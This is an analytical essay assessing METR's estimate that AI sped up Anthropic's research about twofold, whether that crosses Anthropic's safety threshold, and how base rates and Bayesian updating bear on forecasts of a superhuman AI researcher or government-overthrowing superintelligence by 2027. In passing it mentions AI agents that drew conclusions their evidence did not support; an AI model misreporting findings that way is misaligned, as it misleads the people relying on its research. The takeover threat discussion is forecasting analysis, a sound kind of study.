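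When METR added other companies' models to the analysis, the estimate for Anthropic fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR's overall estimate was a factor of about 2, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The estimate combines the index with evidence that isn't public, and most of the team, but not all, agreed with it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, listed many of the same limitations and still thought the central finding significant. That seems right if the finding is that Anthropic has sped up, but the data are much weaker evidence of whether it has sped up by a third or tripled its pace.

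### How much of the increase came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

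Combining METR's 80% with the measured pace of 1.9 gives the AI Futures Project's figure of about 1.7 for AI alone:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

The table shows how much the result depends on the overall pace and on AI's share.

| Overall pace | If AI caused half the acceleration | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
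| 3 times | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |

The dates also don't match, since the 1.9 describes the whole year since October 2025 and the 80% describes October 2026. METR's judgement of about 2 is for October 2026, and combining it with the 80% gives 1.8. The difference is small compared with the spread in the table.

The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. The staff's estimate that they were twelve times as productive came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR gave these polls very little weight.

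Greenblatt's rule for converting a labour speed-up into a research speed-up gives some idea of how far off they may be. If everybody at Anthropic worked twelve times as fast, research would go almost four times as fast, before counting any growth in computing power. A research speed-up of 1.7 requires researchers to work only about 2.6 times as fast. In July, Kwa had estimated 2.8 from the amount of code Anthropic merged. The two figures are close even though one comes from test scores and the other from code, but the comparison depends on Greenblatt's rule, which is a guess.

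### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a substantial speed-up from AI that was less than a doubling.

The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Describing that as "less than two" is accurate but misleading, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid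 slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who had moved from Open Philanthropy to METR, went further after reading her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already.

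Whether she is right depends partly on whether all of the acceleration counts or only the part caused by AI. An overall pace of 1.9 or 2 is roughly a doubling. If only AI's contribution counts, as the wording of Anthropic's August statement suggests, the pace is 1.7, which falls short. With AI causing 80% of the acceleration, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 for AI's contribution alone to amount to a doubling. One year is also a short time to establish that a doubling is sustained.

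The larger problem is that equally good analyses of the same scores give 1.1 and 2.9, so they can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold of 2. Anthropic would need to choose the method in advance, including which models to count and which earlier period to compare them with. Otherwise, anyone who wants to say the company is above or below the threshold can find a reasonable calculation to support the claim.

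ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood in relation to the policy.

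### Who had expected it

METR had reason to expect little or no acceleration, because new ideas become harder to find and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. If that growth stays the same, progress can accelerate markedly only if something else increases a lot. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

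Greenblatt's range happens to match the top row of the table above. If the true overall pace is 1.3, which would not surprise METR, he was right. If AI made progress 1.7 times as fast, the extra speed was more than twice the most he allowed for. Mowshowitz doesn't explain exactly what Greenblatt's figure measured, so scoring it precisely would be unfair. The result also surprised Lifland and colleagues.

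These forecasters knew the subject well and all appear to have erred in the same direction. Mowshowitz has a point when he complains that they should have believed the companies sooner. Anthropic's September estimate of at least 1.5 was closer to METR's result than Greenblatt's range was. But Anthropic's system cards and METR's headline estimate use the same index, so a fault in the index would make both wrong.

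The surprise was also limited. The specialists in the 2025 pilot study gave a 20% chance to a threefold acceleration lasting two years, which is considerably larger than the acceleration METR found. Kwa's disputed July estimate of about 1.8 times for the whole research effort was close to METR's result.

### Missing evidence and an unusual referee

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of an intelligence explosion who wrote that the assessment "is missing too much". Cotra largely agreed about the problem and said the debate most urgently needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

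McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the technical causes of the speed-up. It is harder to apply to a plain number, such as METR's estimate of algorithmic progress, though a competitor might learn even from a number which methods are worth trying.

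The missing material also didn't all support the same side of the argument. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. So it would not necessarily strengthen the case if readers could see it.

METR also depends on the companies it assesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists several disclosures. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

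It isn't clear whether these pressures would raise or lower the estimate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress might please investors. But its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, so a finding that the company had doubled its pace was awkward. The criticism of the August report was awkward too. A second investigator with the same access would help more than further guesses about METR's motives.

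### The earlier period may have been unusually slow

METR listed the possibility that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow as one of the main ways its estimate could be too high. Slow progress in that earlier period would raise the ratio.

In the example of an index that went from 10 points a year to 19, suppose the 10 came from an unlucky stretch and Anthropic's normal rate was 12.5. The acceleration would then be a factor of about 1.5. The normal rate would have to be about 13.6 to bring the acceleration down to the 1.4 that METR found with other companies' models included.

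Anthropic may have had such a stretch because it took longer than its rivals to benefit from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI studied four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of them, apparently because of these models. Their scores jumped once and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. If Anthropic did benefit late, part of its later acceleration was catching up. The episode also shows that one technical advance can sharply speed up progress without AI doing much of the research.

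### Public models and internal ones

Public figures for the whole field show less sign of acceleration. Epoch still estimated that its index had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and OpenAI's models had improved only 17% faster than that. If AI was transforming research at the leading companies, one might expect the index to have been rising faster by the autumn of 2026.

Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged trend. He argues that the internal models rule out that reading. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom he quotes, likewise says that the acceleration is visible only when one counts unreleased models.

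The two sets of figures could both be right. Public models lag behind internal ones, and the field as a whole may not have sped up as much as Anthropic. METR studied a single company, and its result shouldn't be applied to OpenAI or Google without further evidence. The figures could also disagree because the AECI overstates Anthropic's recent gains. If the lag explains the gap, the public index should rise faster once companies release models as good as Anthropic's internal ones. Another year at 14 points would be hard to reconcile with this explanation, unless the best models stayed private.

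### Tests and real work

The AECI consists of well-specified tasks that can be scored automatically or with a marking guide. METR was unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader work, and noted that models were already close to the maximum score on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks. It also thought the index might understate the acceleration, because growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

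In September 2026, the technologist and author Ramez Naam examined data from OpenAI and Google in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This objection is central because the feedback loop needs AI that is better at research, and higher test scores help only if they lead to that.

OpenAI's November figures partly counter Naam's argument, since its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks had doubled since March. But changes in what researchers delegated may explain part of that rise, so Naam could still be right about tasks of constant difficulty. METR's interviews also partly counter the argument, because they suggest that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and a tool can save researchers a lot of time while still failing at complete projects. That would also fit the experiment in which agents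 did all the engineering for two research papers but drew conclusions their evidence did not support.

Revenue measures usefulness without relying on a test. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total's growth would have sped up anyway as Anthropic's share increased. If 90% of initial revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and the other 10% grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither part's growth rate changes.

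### A faster pace and a runaway loop

METR measured a single shift to a steeper trend, whereas in an intelligence explosion the trend would have to keep getting steeper. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that he now thought it much more likely that AI would soon automate all AI research, because AI was already speeding up research more than he had realised and was improving faster. He thought it only moderately more likely that an explosion would follow, since that depends on whether the self-improvement loop is strong enough to keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips.

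Feedback from AI can speed up progress considerably without making it accelerate indefinitely. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reaction, k is the amount of further progress that each unit of progress leads to. As long as k is below 1, the feedback multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − k). Suppose people and chips alone would add 10 points a year to an index, and k is 0.4. The yearly total is then 16.7 points, so progress holds steady at about 1.7 times the speed it would have without AI's help.

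The same formula allows a rough comparison with Cunningham and colleagues' September calculation. Dividing their estimated productivity gain of 9% per index point by the 15% that a self-sustaining loop would need gives a k of 0.6, which corresponds to a pace 2.5 times as fast. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, METR's figures imply a k of about 0.4 at an overall pace of 1.9, and between 0.2 and 0.6 at paces from 1.3 to 3. The two approaches use quite different data, but both put the loop below the self-sustaining point.

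The estimate of 0.4 for k may be too low, because the formula assumes that the feedback has had time to settle. If only the first round of extra progress has happened so far, a pace of 1.7 implies a k of 0.7. There is also no reason for k to stay constant while AI takes over more of the work. A rise from 0.4 to 0.8 would increase the pace from 1.7 to 5 times, which would still not be an explosion in the strict sense. METR mentions signs that some growth rates had recently increased again. A rising k could explain this, but so could a few good models in a row.

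METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the following twelve months. It was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

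Some people have drawn much stronger conclusions. Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" is important because the calculation assumes that the acceleration continues. Mother Jones notes that the people most worried about such outcomes form a small, closely connected group, and that Cotra and Paul Christiano, for instance, are married. Agreement within this group shouldn't be treated as agreement between independent judges.

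### Christiano's one in three

Christiano had long been the best-known defender of gradual progress, so his reaction drew particular attention. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He thinks laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence partway through the intelligence explosion.

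The forecast is less of a reversal than it seems, because he had already given a fast takeoff a 30% chance in 2022, before AI reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. The change is in how soon he thinks it could happen. Under his 2018 definition, a superintelligence in 2027 would count as a fast takeoff if it then doubled world output in a year, since output has not yet come close to doubling in four years.

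METR's measurement supports only part of this forecast. It makes an early date for automated research more likely, but the forecast also requires the loop to strengthen a great deal within months and the resulting AI to be able to defeat a state. METR measured neither of these, though Christiano has reasons for both, including a detailed scenario.

He gave a probability and a deadline, which Yudkowsky and Hanson never did for a takeoff. The forecast will get a Brier score of 0.11 if no such system exists by mid-November 2027 and 0.44 if one does. Judges might struggle to tell whether an AI could overthrow a government if it had not tried. Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. If they do slow down substantially, the forecast's condition will fail and nobody will be able to score it.

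## What base rates the record supports

A base rate depends on which past forecasts it includes, and forecasts about self-improving AI fall into at least five classes with different records. The table counts each closed question once, however many people answered it. "Too early" means forecasters expected more progress than occurred, or expected it sooner. "Too late" means the reverse.

| Kind of forecast | Closed | Too early | Too late | About right | Open examples |
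|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated arrival of human-level or self-improving AI | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Vinge's 2030 limit, Clark's 2028 |
| Benchmark milestones | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | Metaculus's two questions on general AI |
| How much AI speeds up work or research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | A threefold acceleration before 2029 |
| Company deadlines | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | OpenAI's AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Shape of takeoff | 0 | – | – | – | All of them |

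The eight failed arrival forecasts include Good's two, the one that *Life* attributed to Minsky, and Vinge's "within thirty years". Yudkowsky made two more, predicting his own team's AI for 2005–2020 and infinite computing power for 2025. The last two come from the 1972 survey of computer scientists, in which two groups gave deadlines that passed in 1992 and 2022.

The dates forecasters predicted were too late for the olympiad gold medal, three other test scores and the game *Diplomacy*, and too early for two scores on SWE-bench Verified. Christiano was right to doubt that AI would solve the olympiad's hardest problem.

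The verdicts on speed-ups are the least certain. Experts overestimated the speed-up in METR's 2025 trial of programmers. Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project's August 2026 model both predicted less acceleration than METR then estimated at Anthropic, so two of the three verdicts depend on a single estimate. Among the company deadlines, Amodei's two forecasts about code set dates that were too early, and OpenAI met its deadline for an AI research intern only by its own account.

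Forecasters have mostly expected AI to take over whole jobs sooner than it has, while underestimating how soon it would do well on tests. One likely reason they were too early about jobs is that replacing a researcher also requires abilities the tests don't measure. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on AGI. They also find no evidence on how to weigh an AI researcher's knowledge against a professional forecaster's skill.

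The count of eight to zero exaggerates the contrast, though, because nobody can know that a predicted arrival date is too late until such an AI exists.

### Eight failures and Laplace's rule

Eight failures in eight attempts give a success rate of zero, which would be a foolish probability to put on the ninth. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a more sensible estimate in the eighteenth century. Assume that forecasts in the class come true at some fixed rate, and that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before any results come in. After s successes in n attempts, the chance of success next time is

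(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After n failures and no successes, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next forecast comes true at 1/(n + 2), which is 50% before the first attempt, 33% after one failure and 10% after eight. The estimate falls because a high success rate makes a run of failures unlikely. If half of all such forecasts came true, eight failures in a row would happen one time in 256, but at a success rate of 5% they would happen about two times in three. A rate as high as 31% can't be ruled out, since it would still produce eight straight failures about one time in twenty.

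A new forecast of this kind therefore starts with a 10% chance of coming true. But that figure is easy to move by redrawing the class:

| Class | Successes | Chance for the next forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Company deadlines | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| Dated arrivals, leaving out Good's 1959 forecast, the disputed Minsky quotation and the 1972 survey | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| All eight dated arrivals | 0 of 8 | 10% |
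| The fifteen failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data | 0 of 15 | 6% |
| The eight, counting each survey respondent separately | 0 of about 45 | 2% |

Counting years instead of forecasts puts the chance for 2027 at 1 in 70, because nobody built such an AI in any of the 68 years from 1959 to 2026. That calculation treats every year as an equal attempt, but the effort put into AI has varied greatly. Sarma and colleagues note that Lenat's Cyc, the most ambitious single AI project of the 1980s boom, received roughly $500 million over a decade. They estimate that large technology companies spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure.

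The eight failures are also not independent. Good and Yudkowsky made two each, and Vinge and Yudkowsky both extrapolated computing power. If the eight contain only about three independent judgements, the rule gives 20%. The newest forecasts have the same problem. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments.

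Leaving out open forecasts also affects the estimate. If self-improving AI arrived in 2028, Vinge's and Clark's forecasts would both come true at once, and the estimate would rise from 10% to about a quarter. The new estimate would be useless for predicting the event, which would already have happened.

For a one-time event, people who predict that nothing will change always have the better track record. *Hurdles of using forecasting*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year.

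Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 2% chance every year and another always gives it 0%. After 49 years without a catastrophe, their total Brier penalties are 0.02 and 0. If one happens in the fiftieth year, the totals become 0.98 and 1. The better forecaster therefore has the worse score until the event happens, and only a slightly better one afterward. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that habits that work well on short-term questions, such as expecting things to change slowly, may fail on long-term ones.

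### How much weight present measurements deserve

Someone who starts by giving a forecast a 10% chance of being right puts the odds at nine to one against it. To reach even odds, they need evidence that is nine times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. Starting from 2%, they would need evidence about fifty times as likely, and from 40%, only one and a half times as likely.

The case for relying on measurements from 2026 is that earlier forecasters had nothing comparable. Good and Vinge couldn't measure how much AI was contributing to AI research, because it was contributing almost nothing. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra describes it, is a pace double the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, where AI could plausibly explain the doubling. The company said in its share sale filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this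 threshold. None of the eight failed forecasts of arrival had both a written threshold and an outside measurement close to it.

Analysts can also check whether a trend is accelerating without waiting for a takeoff. Epoch AI fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to past scores, then compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Sarma and colleagues rate growth in computing power and investment among the most robust signals, and specific dates among the least. They base these ratings on how consistent and independent the signals are, not on how often the signals proved right. Language models drafted most of their review, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it.

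Moravec's record is a good reason for caution. He projected computer speed soundly, but this was no guide to when human-level minds would arrive, because he had no measure of what else they required. METR's finding could have the same weakness, because it concerns well-defined tasks. Infobae reports that the finding also compares a single year with a baseline of only nineteen months, from March 2024 to October 2025.

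Ramez Naam, who had already questioned the evidence for an intelligence explosion, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI progress on real work lags well behind the trend lines. He found that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implied. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so his evidence comes from OpenAI and Google and doesn't directly contradict METR's result.

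A deeper objection is that sceptics and optimists can both explain away almost any result. *Underdetermination at the frontier* quotes a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that it will be hard to settle the matter in advance with evidence. If models are bad at using a mouse and keyboard, for example, a sceptic can call that a bottleneck, while an optimist can blame poor software that somebody will soon fix.

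The essay compares this to two predictions by the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, both reasonable when he made them. He proposed an unseen planet to explain an oddity in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune. He proposed another to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but that planet did not exist.

This objection is weaker where the two sides agree on a test beforehand, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did with the olympiad. Current measurements deserve most of the weight in forecasts of how fast AI will improve over the next year. The record of past forecasts matters more for judging whether fast improvement will lead to an AI that can replace researchers, because forecasters have repeatedly mistaken progress on one part for progress on the whole.

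### Whether limiting a claim helped

Forecasters have limited their claims in several ways, each with a different effect on what a reader learns and what a judge can check. The scores for Vinge, Yudkowsky and Good depend on assumptions about how confident they were.

| Form of claim | Example | Accuracy | Information given | Ease of refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single deadline | Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Missed, with a Brier score of 1 if he was certain | High | Easy |
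| Range | Yudkowsky, 2001: his team's AI passes human level in 2005–2020 | Missed, with a score of 0.64 if he was 80% sure | Less, as the range widens | Easy once the range has closed |
| Condition | Good, 1959: a useful brain in about 1972–1989, if anyone builds one within a century | A score of 0.16 if his overall probability was 40% | Little unless he also says how likely the condition is | Hard, since the condition stays open until about 2059 |
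| Refusal | Kokotajlo, 2021: a scenario that stops before AGI | Good on the years he covered, no score for takeoff | None about what he left out | Impossible for the part he left out |

Good has the best score of the three forecasters who can be scored, but that doesn't show that he knew more, since anyone who had put 10% on the same range would have scored 0.01. Vinge's failed deadline and his still-open range make a cleaner comparison, because the only relevant difference between them is that the range ends seven years later.

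Ranges could have helped more if Good, Yudkowsky and Carlini's respondents had made theirs wide enough.

Some forecasts sound cautious but make strong claims. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an olympiad gold medal by 2025, which meant they were almost 98% confident that it would not happen. Lifland's practice of setting his dates later than his model's is another example, because an adjustment that always moves the date later assumes that the errors all lie in one direction. The practice looked sensible in December 2025 but much less so in November 2026, when he moved his forecast to 2027.

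Forecasters who limited their claims tended to score better than they would have with unqualified predictions, mainly because they had claimed less. Too few cases have been scored to show that they understood the future better. The most useful limit was a probability with a deadline, which let Clark and Christiano admit doubt in forecasts whose error anyone can calculate. Altman also admitted doubt when he said of OpenAI's research targets, "We may totally fail at this goal", but his remark would fit any outcome.

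### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about chips and became a schedule for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace with the predicted improvement. Warnings can have this effect too. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

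Other forecasts are meant to prevent what they predict. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, then called for the whole industry to pause. If companies did pause, the AI researcher would arrive later, and the forecast would look wrong because companies had acted on it.

In some cases no published forecast can be right. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of arriving next year if nobody reacts, but companies will pause, cutting the chance to 10%, if a trusted forecaster puts it at 50% or more. Any forecast of at least 50% then makes the real chance 10%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 60%. An accurate forecast is possible if the reaction is more gradual. If each published percentage point lowers the real chance by half a point, she can publish 40%, because 60 minus 20 is 40.

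Forecasters usually avoid this problem by adding a condition such as "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* objects that nobody can resolve such a question if people do take action. This became a practical concern in 2026. OpenAI announced pauses in some of its training in August and September, and several leading companies backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, though Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express.

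Partial pauses are harder to judge than a complete stop. For example, a superhuman AI researcher might arrive in February 2028, after the leading companies paused training for ten weeks in 2027. If ten weeks is too short to be "substantial", the forecast missed by less than two months; otherwise, it is void. A judge who instead extended the deadline by ten weeks, to about 10 March, would say the forecast came true.

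Forecasters can prevent much of this by publishing three numbers. For example, a forecaster might give the AI a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and put the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%, which a judge can score whatever companies do. The two conditional figures are more useful for decisions, because the difference between them is the forecaster's estimate of a slowdown's effect. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for that reason.

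A judge still needs an agreed way to tell whether a slowdown occurred. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197*, from early December 2026, mentions one possible measure, the perplexity of base models (how badly they predict text before further training). OpenAI published this figure for its own models over time and suggested that such data could help the industry pace itself. Perplexity would miss progress from later training, so it couldn't settle the question alone.

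### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Lifland and colleagues say only that this is "likely" without a slowdown, which I read as 60%. Their forecast gives a date for an arrival, so its starting probability is 10%.

METR's measurement should raise that figure, but nobody knows by exactly how much. Suppose a finding like METR's had an 80% chance of appearing if a superhuman researcher were coming in 2027, and a 20% chance if not, since progress can speed up and then stall, or the measurement can be wrong. The finding would then be four times as likely in the first case, which would raise 10% to 31%. The 2% and 17% in the table of classes would rise to about 8% and 44%. All three results are below 60%, but the ratio of four is a guess, and a ratio of fourteen would raise 10% to about 60%.

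The other classes support different conclusions. Forecasters have usually predicted benchmark results too late, which would favour an early date for a superhuman AI researcher, but building one is a different kind of achievement from reaching a test score. If METR is right, the same team's forecast of the speed-up was also too slow. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that better modelling had made them somewhat more confident, but METR's result overturned their dates less than three months later. That is a reason to doubt the precision of their dates, though not to assume that the dates are now too early.

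The record of company deadlines suggests a delay, and it is relevant because much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. The team's forecast allowed almost fourteen months, to the end of 2027. If Todd's finding about AI leaders' promises applies here, the wait could be up to three times as long, until the spring of 2030. The title of the team's post further claims that the intelligence explosion itself will happen in 2027, but there is no base rate for that claim because no forecasts in the takeoff class have closed.

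A probability of about one in three seems fair for 2027 if nobody slows down. That is well above what the old record alone would support and somewhat below the team's estimate. Mowshowitz puts it at a little under 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Even if one does exist, the forecast may be hard to score, because a company could come to prefer its AI researchers to human ones without firing anyone or telling the public.
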